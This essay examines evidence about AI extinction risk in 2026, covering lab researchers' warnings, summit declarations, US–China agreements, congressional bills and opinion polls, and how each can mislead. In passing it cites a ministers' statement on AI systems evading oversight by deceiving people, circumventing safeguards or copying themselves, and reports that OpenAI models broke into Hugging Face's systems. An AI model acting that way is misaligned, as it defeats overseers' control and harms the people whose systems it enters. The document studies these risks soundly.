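By July 2026, employees at some labs may have risked almost nothing by signing. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with management. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signers on launch day, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have worried about future employers, online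 abuse or their own managers, or preferred privacy. Anonymous signatures add to the count, but outsiders cannot check them or sort them by profession.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, one of the employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, resigned from Anthropic about six weeks later. In a post on X he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but could not leave the race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. His July signature alone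 did not show how strong his view was.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed in July, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his post, which shows that the estimate of more than 10% reported by CBS News covered the next ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic, despite its efforts, still had no plan for aligning a superintelligent system. This remark may be more useful evidence than the estimate, because he is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, while nobody can check a probability of extinction.

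Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, then backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. At the end of the month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies by current and former lab researchers. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

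Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. The argument had hardly changed, but by September the public had turned against data centres, which probably made people more receptive. Lichtenberg also mentions the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't infer from the size of the audience whether Coxon was right or how many of his colleagues agreed.

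### Why the estimates cannot be averaged

Statements by named people can't be combined into a claim that lab researchers put the risk at about 10%, because they don't describe the same event. Hubinger gave a time frame of ten years, while the reports of Nanda's estimate mention none. Christiano was talking about loss of control, which some people might survive, and gave no number. Coxon told the BBC that there was a "strong chance" of everyone dying if development did not slow down, which depends on what companies and governments do. Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are also minimums, so "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

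The larger problem is that these people volunteered, and asking them all an identical question would not solve it. If 950 of 1,000 lab researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 50 put it at 20%, their average is 2.9%. If only five researchers post their estimates, all of them from the group of 50, the published average is 20%. Five more volunteers from that group would make the published average look better supported but bring it no closer to 2.9%. A researcher who thinks the risk is 2% has little reason to announce it, and Palisade's project set out to collect testimony from people who were worried.

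The volunteers did not speak independently either. Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same company and were responding to the same post. Their statements show that some well-informed people inside the labs seriously believe in the danger, but they are not a sample that can be used to estimate how many do.

### Objections and replies

Some critics suspect the companies of acting in their own interest. A lab might welcome a slowdown that holds back its rivals, or rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, objected that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

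Coxon's circumstances partly answer this. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still had a financial interest in the industry, however, because he owned shares in OpenAI. The objection is also stronger against executives than against their staff. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, believes the warnings but distrusts the companies that repeat them. He took part in the Palisade project and accused the companies of exaggerating how much they need one another's cooperation before they can slow down.

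Critics also say that talk of extinction is publicity, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. In 2023, some accused the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of feeding hype. The institute replied that it assumed very capable AI was possible and might be wrong about that. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the researchers in Palisade's videos also insisted that they were sincere. These assurances are weak evidence, because someone engaged in marketing would offer them too. Giving up shares is stronger evidence of sincerity, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

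Vague wording is harder to defend. Nolan calls the text of *Pacing the Frontier* "slightly vague", and one of its signers, Lauren Deason of Meta, wrote that people would need much more clarity about what pacing the frontier means. John Schulman, who signed as chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason to sign anyway, which is that the statement helps to create common knowledge, so that people at rival companies know that the others also see a possible need to coordinate. A vague text can do that, perhaps better than a precise one, because more people will sign it. But a signature on a vaguer text is weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

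The Chinese government was criticising an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026, not the staff statement of July. The essay called for the industry to slow down and said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* article, whose title can make it look as though the target was the staff statement. That statement asked for an international effort, and one signatory, Michael Thiessen of Google, wanted to work with China because it had shown interest in cooperating. Another signatory, Dylan Moore of OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced.

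## Reading government declarations and laws

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international effort on AI. By then, governments had held four AI summits and adopted a declaration at each. These declarations are the usual evidence that states take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but summaries of them often use stronger language. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries at Bletchley Park had agreed that AI poses a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The declaration refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It does not mention harm to humanity as a whole, and its wording would also cover a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down one country's hospitals for a month.

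### A scale for official texts

Five questions help to separate what governments agreed to from what the headlines suggest. Each gets a score from 0 to 2.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: what is the worst outcome in the text? | Nothing on the scale of a catastrophe | Catastrophic or "severe" harm, or loss of human control | Extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power |
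| Signers: did the US and China sign? | Neither | One of them | Both |
| Force: does it bind anyone? | General intentions | A specific promise that outsiders can check | A law or treaty with penalties |
| Backing: is there money or an institution behind it? | None for this risk | Announced | Already at work |
| Follow-up: did later texts keep up what it said about the risk? | No | In part | Yes, or they strengthened it |

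The question about signers singles out the US and China because companies in those two countries train nearly all of the most capable models. Here are the scores for the summit texts and for the agreement that the two countries reached in September 2026:

| Text | Harm | Signers | Force | Backing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
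| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |

A dash means that the text named no catastrophic harm for later texts to repeat. Adding the scores together would be a mistake, because a text can attract many signatures by committing nobody to anything.

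### Catastrophic risk in the four summit texts

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mentions catastrophic harm and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic description of the alignment problem, but not extinction. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, including in the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. A government could therefore do nothing and say that action had not been appropriate. The US backed the declaration with a separate announcement at the summit of an AI Safety Institute that would evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

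The Seoul summit's three documents all appear in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration and its annex on 21 May 2024. The declaration mentions only a "broad range of risks". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which recognises that severe risks could come from AI systems that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying themselves without permission.

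The Seoul ministers' statement describes how people might lose control of AI much more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration does. The word "catastrophic" appears in none of the Seoul documents, however, so a word count would wrongly suggest that governments had backed away from the subject. The ministers hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France, for thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would become severe if nobody took precautions. China, Brazil and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand did. The leaders agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

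The Paris statement of February 2025 does not include the thresholds. It praises the two earlier summits for their work on safety and promises to keep addressing AI's risks to the reliability of information, but it mentions no catastrophic harm. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classifies the statement as a non-binding instrument. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories and noted that the US and the UK had refused to sign.

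The two governments gave very different reasons. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. As with the pause letter, those who refuse may think the text goes too far or not far enough.

The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 dropped the subject altogether. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The nearest passage, on "Secure and Trusted AI", calls for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and recognises the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a few pages. Governments also "take note" of seven initiatives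 and guides, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them.

This text attracted the most signatures. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations, the embassy's list has 87 countries and two organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91. The US, the UK, China and Russia are all on the embassy's list. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated nine days before the summit ended, is almost identical to the final text, so if negotiators removed any language about risk, they had done so by then.

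Follow-up can also appear outside the summit series. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 repeats Bletchley's phrase about "unintended issues of control" in describing the dangers the most capable models might pose. The preamble imposes no duties, but other parts of the Act require the developers of such models to assess and reduce these risks, and developers who don't comply can be fined. The Bletchley Declaration therefore gets a 1 for follow-up, although the last two summits dropped its main concern.

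### The report that governments commission

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the same summits. Governments commission it, but independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio write it. The ministers in Seoul welcomed an interim edition, and the leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate". No government signs the contents, so the scale above does not apply to it.

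Governments asked for the report, which shows that they thought the risks of advanced AI were worth a regular scientific assessment. Its content shows how a group of experts interprets the evidence about those risks. For example, the 2026 edition includes forecasting experts' estimate of a 20% chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress, but it would be wrong to write that governments put the chance at 20%, or even that they consider the question sensible.

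The 2026 edition came out in the same month as the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention it. Someone who followed only the declarations would think official interest in severe risks had ended, while someone who followed only the scientific report would see no change since Seoul.

### The United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, which he prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". A reader who doesn't know this could easily conclude that the two governments had begun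 talks about machines far more capable than people.

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. But ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's version, which is nearly the same text with "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". Any count of official documents that mention superintelligence will have to leave out American ones that use the word in Trump's sense.

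The accounts match on substance. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported the dialogue, a round in November and the channel for incidents. The channel's purpose is less clear. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody has said how serious an incident must be to qualify or what each side would tell the other. For instance, it is unclear whether the US would have to tell China about a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The September agreement gets 1 for force only because it includes a date that outsiders can check.

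The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described contrasting approaches, while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement. They can both be right, because a president can oppose global rules and still accept a few between two countries. Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence. He didn't define the term and, given his new vocabulary, may have meant AI in general.

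A day later, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how it would work. There is therefore much better evidence for the dialogue announced in September, because both governments published that plan, while only one official described the military agreement. The military agreement also covers only who makes decisions in war, which is a small part of the worry about losing control of AI.

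### Three proposals in Congress

Unlike a declaration, a law could stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stricter state laws in place.

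Beyond that, the bills differ a good deal. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

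None of the three is law, so each gets a 0 for force, however strict its wording. A bill needs only one sponsor, and most bills never pass. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before they introduce it. Because regulation is popular with voters, legislators may also propose a bill they expect to fail. The proposals are good evidence that some members of Congress are willing to propose strong measures publicly, but weak evidence about Congress as a whole.

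Even so, sponsoring a bill can be politically riskier than signing a summit declaration. A company stands to lose money if the government can block its product, so it has a reason to campaign against the bill's sponsors. Nobody loses money when 89 governments and organisations take note of a playbook. The SAFE AI Act's one Republican backer is also worth watching, because a bill usually needs votes from both parties to pass a divided Congress.

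### Why the wording and the signatures mislead

Diplomats usually adopt declarations by consensus, so a single government can block a word. If each delegation independently had a 5% chance of refusing to sign a text that mentions extinction, the word would stay in 57% of the time among the 11 signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration, 23% of the time among the 29 at Bletchley and about 1% of the time among the 89 on the embassy's list for New Delhi. In each case, 95% of governments would have accepted the word, so its absence is weak evidence that most signatories reject the idea.

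Delegations influence one another, and the number of signatories alone doesn't determine how specific a declaration is. In Seoul, 28 delegations of ministers agreed on a more specific text than 11 leaders had the day before. Leaders' declarations tend to cover a whole subject in a page or two, while ministers and their officials have more room for detail. A fair comparison between summits would compare leaders' declarations only with each other.

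The host also shapes the declaration, because it chooses the summit's themes and usually writes the first draft. Britain called its event the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how India shifted attention from frontier risks to development and practical uses. India had an industrial interest in doing so, and Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the summit closed with a $200 billion boost. Some of the change in wording from Bletchley to New Delhi therefore reflects a change of host, and is weak evidence of whether the other governments had changed their minds.

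Governments may also sign for reasons unrelated to AI. The September agreement was part of a package that included lower tariffs, Chinese purchases of American coal and two pandas for a US zoo. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, which gave both sides a reason to announce smaller ones. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the Shenzhen meeting as mainly about building a relationship of "strategic stability", and a dialogue on AI serves that aim whether or not either leader fears the technology. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued.

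A good counterargument is that a reluctant government's signature is stronger evidence of mainstream concern than an enthusiast's, because a government that has warned about AI for years would probably have signed anyway. Trump agreed to a channel for AI incidents even though he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted.

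A government's signature is weaker evidence that its leaders worry about AI when the government has other reasons to sign. To take an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a government's leaders privately see AI as a serious danger. An enthusiastic government that likes to be seen at signing events might sign 95% of the time if its leaders see a danger and 90% of the time if they don't, so its signature raises the chance only to 21%. A reluctant government might sign 40% of the time if its leaders see a danger and 10% of the time if they don't, so its signature raises the chance to 50%. But if the text comes with an attractive trade deal, the reluctant government's rates might rise to 60% and 45%, and its signature would raise the chance only to 25%.

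A reluctant government may also sign because negotiators have removed whatever it objected to. Under Trump, the US refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but signed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The declaration does not contain the word "safety", and in November Trump was still arguing against global rules, so the signature doesn't show that the US had come to support international cooperation on AI safety.

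## Reading opinion polls of the public

A poll from September 2026 can support the claim that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans believe AI could destroy humanity, depending on which answers are counted. The research firm Public First ran it for Politico and asked people how large they thought the risk was. According to Anadolu Agency, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% or so could not say.

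| Answers a writer counts | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant or higher | 37% |
| Moderate or higher | 63% |
| Any risk at all | 78% |

Most reports cited the 63% figure, but some misdescribed what it measured. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement about risk as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented it as terror. Someone can think their house has a moderate risk of fire, and buy a smoke alarm, without feeling afraid.

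### What to check in a single poll

Public First questioned 2,064 adults online and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, questioned 2,140 people later that month, but Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives its margin as 2.9 points. For a purely random sample of *n* people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most 98/√*n* points, which comes to 2.2 for Public First and 2.1 for AP-NORC. Pollsters also weight their answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population, and this makes the results less certain. AP-NORC's margin seems to include this added uncertainty while Public First's seems not to, so AP-NORC's poll is not necessarily less accurate.

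Margins of error don't account for non-response bias. AP-NORC uses a probability-based panel, which invites people at random. Other pollsters use opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves, and rely on weighting to correct for differences between the panel and the public. Weighting can give a sample the right share of young people or Trump voters, but it can't ensure that the young people who joined the panel worry about AI as much as those who didn't.

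Earlier questions can influence later answers. A person who has just answered five questions about AI systems escaping human control will probably rate the risk of extinction higher than someone who has just answered five about medical research. Fox News warns readers of its own AI poll that question wording and order can affect the results. Readers often can't check the order, because pollsters may publish only some of their questions. YouGov notes that *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of its poll results, leaves out 66 other questions. The order of the answer options can matter too, so Pew Research Center (2026) switches the first two options in one of its AI questions for some respondents, so that neither benefits from always coming first.

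Public First began polling on 13 September, five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. It surveyed people during a week of alarming news, and they might have answered the same question with less alarm in a quieter month.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked directly about human survival, while AP-NORC and CBS News asked about the pace of AI development. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between safety and innovation. Reuters and Ipsos asked voters whether politicians take the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

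| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher, 7% none |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | Which matters more, safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | – | Pace of development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
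| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, 25% not |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Published 7 October | Voters | Whether the administration and Congress take AI's risks seriously enough | Most said no |

Most Americans seem to want AI companies to be more careful, but how many say they want them to stop depends on the options a poll offers. Public First offered two main positions, and 48% chose the view that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said it should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. People who wanted a slowdown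 had no obvious answer in Public First's poll, so some of the 48% would probably have chosen that option if they could. The CBS result fits this explanation.

Support for safety rules also depends on the trade-off in the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. But when Public First asked about falling behind other countries, only 43% would accept this for the sake of safer systems, and 37% would rather take the risk and keep the US in the lead. Most people would see no harm to themselves from a slower industry, while many Americans would consider losing to China a serious harm. A politician could cite either result as the public's view of safety rules.

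AP-NORC's poll is weaker evidence of concern about existential risk than it first appears. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a respondent might have been thinking of machines taking over the world or of an insurance company letting software reject claims. About as many gave the same rating to protecting workers. The question about the pace of AI development doesn't mention catastrophe either, and someone might think AI is developing too fast because schools can't keep up with it.

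Small differences between polls on the pace of AI are weak evidence that opinion has changed. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about it twice in May 2026, in similar but not identical words. The first time, 71% said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later the share was in the mid-60s, judging from the figures for Democrats, independents and Republicans. The change in wording or ordinary sampling error could explain most of the difference.

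### Why "concerned", "some risk" and "likely" give different numbers

Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 think there is a 60% chance that AI will end humanity, 50 think there is a 10% chance, and 30 think the chance is one in a thousand. If a pollster asks whether AI is likely to end humanity, 20 will say yes. If asked whether there is at least a moderate risk, 70 might say yes, since a 10% chance of everyone dying is not small. If asked whether they are concerned, those 70 will probably say yes, along with a few of the others who think even one chance in a thousand is too many. The three polls would report about 20%, 70% and 75%, even though each person's beliefs were the same in all three.

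Real polls show a similar pattern. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov had asked in February and March 2026 how concerned people were that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and only 41% were concerned. YouGov's question covered every technology, not just AI, which should have raised the figure. News that came out between the two polls may explain part of the difference, but the wording also matters. Something that "could potentially threaten" survival might never do any harm, so people can be much less pessimistic and still be concerned about it.

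"Concerned" on a scale also covers a wide range of feelings. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were "very" concerned with the 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Two polls from the spring about AI in general show how much the format can matter. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how concerned they were about AI, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. That same week, YouGov (2026) let people tick as many feelings about AI as they liked from a list, and 47% ticked "concerned". A scale makes everyone think about how concerned they are and offers a mild answer that is easy to accept, while a list lets people skip a feeling that hardly applies to them.

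Questions that use the word "likely" don't give consistent results either. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity go extinct. But *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of adults told YouGov and Yahoo News in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The samples differed, but that alone could hardly have doubled the result. Perhaps some people took "destroy humanity" less literally than "go extinct" and were thinking of what AI might do to friendship, work or art.

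SmarterArticles argues that the warnings of September 2026 raised public belief in the danger, because Public First's figure was 63% and the earlier one was 53%, but the two polls asked different questions, so their results can't be compared. The 53% thought destruction was likely, while many of the 63% saw only a moderate risk. Comparing the 53% with the 37% who told Public First that the risk was significant or almost certain would suggest that belief fell, but that comparison is invalid for the same reason.

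The option to say "don't know" explains some of the other gaps. About 15% of Public First's respondents gave no rating, compared with 2% in Quinnipiac's question on survival. Among Public First's respondents who gave a rating, 74% said the risk was at least moderate, close to Quinnipiac's 73%. The match is partly luck, since the questions differ, but it shows that a pollster can add ten points to a headline figure just by discouraging people from saying they are unsure.

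The polls compared here differ in several ways at once, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording. Ezra Karger's "1 in X" experiment, described earlier, came closer. A new format and a few examples changed the public's median answer by a factor of 600,000, so a ten-point gap between two polls with different wording is weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

### Where AI catastrophe ranks

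In most of these questions, people can say they are concerned about as many things as they like. When they have to pick their top issues, far fewer choose AI catastrophe. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of them chose AI because of jobs or data centres, so the share who chose it because of extinction must be smaller.

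Jain also reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues. Since 27% thought extinction likely overall, about 2% of voters both thought it likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters, and rounding in the published figures could account for the difference. Voters who said AI would probably wipe out humanity were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

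The article's title is too strong in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter may believe that AI will end humanity in a century and still choose prices and healthcare because she has bills to pay this month. She may also doubt that any politician could do much about AI. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would change that. Both spoke before the July attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI might rank higher now.

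Present harms also come first when people rate several worries separately. In the YouGov survey where 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Even among ways for humanity to end, AI is not the most common choice. YouGov's 2025 poll asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction:

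| Cause | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |
| A zombie apocalypse | 3% |

This poll is from August 2025, more than a year before Coxon's resignation. It also measures which cause people think is most likely to end humanity, not how worried they are, so someone could pick nuclear war without expecting it to happen. A few people in any poll joke or click at random, which probably explains the 3% who chose zombies.

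In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. These answers don't separate existential risks from lesser harms, so the 33% can't be read as the share of people worried about existential risk. A terrorist using AI to design a virus that killed everyone would fall under the first answer, and an autonomous agent emptying people's bank accounts would fall under the second.

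People also raise more immediate worries when asked open questions. When YouGov had an AI interviewer talk with people in the UK about AI, 32% brought up misuse and harms such as fraud, deepfakes and abuse, and 26% brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver whose main worry about AI was his own job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said people could relate to it. In a poll that ranks worries, he would count as worried about jobs, but he might well have told Quinnipiac that he was concerned about human survival.

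A poll with a closed list of concerns can give a misleading ranking if the list leaves a subject out, because respondents can't choose that subject. SmarterArticles points out that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a Gallup poll of March 2026, and takes this as a sign that Americans don't raise AI as a concern. But the omission shows only that Gallup didn't ask about AI.

Some critics of warnings about extinction fear that they draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Tim van Erven raised a similar objection to the surveys of AI researchers. Rankings always make worries appear to compete, because one can rise only if another falls, whereas ratings allow people to call several things important. About half of AP-NORC's respondents rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, although only 12% of the likely voters in *Trump and AI* put innovation ahead of safety.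 Similarly, large majorities in September were concerned about human survival and wanted the government to protect workers, so a person can hold both concerns. Testing whether reading about extinction makes people care less about jobs or privacy requires an experiment in which a random half of the participants read about extinction before everyone rates the present harms.

### Agreement, guesses and advocacy

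Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, a habit called acquiescence. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both statements. They may have done so out of habit, but they may also have believed both, since a technology can have both harmful and valuable outcomes.

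Statements that contradict each other are a better test of acquiescence. In the same survey, 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. No more than 34.9% of people can have agreed with every statement, and the true share is probably much lower. Acquiescence can inflate agreement in a poll that asks people whether they agree that AI threatens humanity, but it couldn't produce a large majority alone. It is also less of a problem for the autumn polls, which mostly asked people to choose between positions or place themselves on a scale.

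Many respondents haven't thought much about the subject. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 40% said they understood the issues around AI "not very much" or "not at all". A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only about half of Americans had thought about AI's long-term effects with any regularity. People with no view may choose an answer anyway, because it is quicker than explaining that they have none.

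Random guessing usually makes a large majority look smaller. If a fifth of Quinnipiac's respondents had no view and chose evenly among the four answers, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", half of them, or 10% of the whole sample, would count as concerned. The other 63 points of the 73% would come from the 80% of people with real views, so 79% of that group would be concerned. Guesses can inflate a majority only if they lean towards it, for example because the question mentions a threat and "somewhat concerned" seems like the sensible reply.

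Two polls about the pace of AI suggest that people with no view mostly choose one of the calmer answers when they can't say they are unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer in February, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's published results for September had no such group. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in both polls, at 63% and 64%, but "about right" was 19% in Pew's poll and 27% in AP-NORC's, and "too slow" was 2% and 8%. The polls were seven months apart, however, so real changes in opinion may explain some of the difference.

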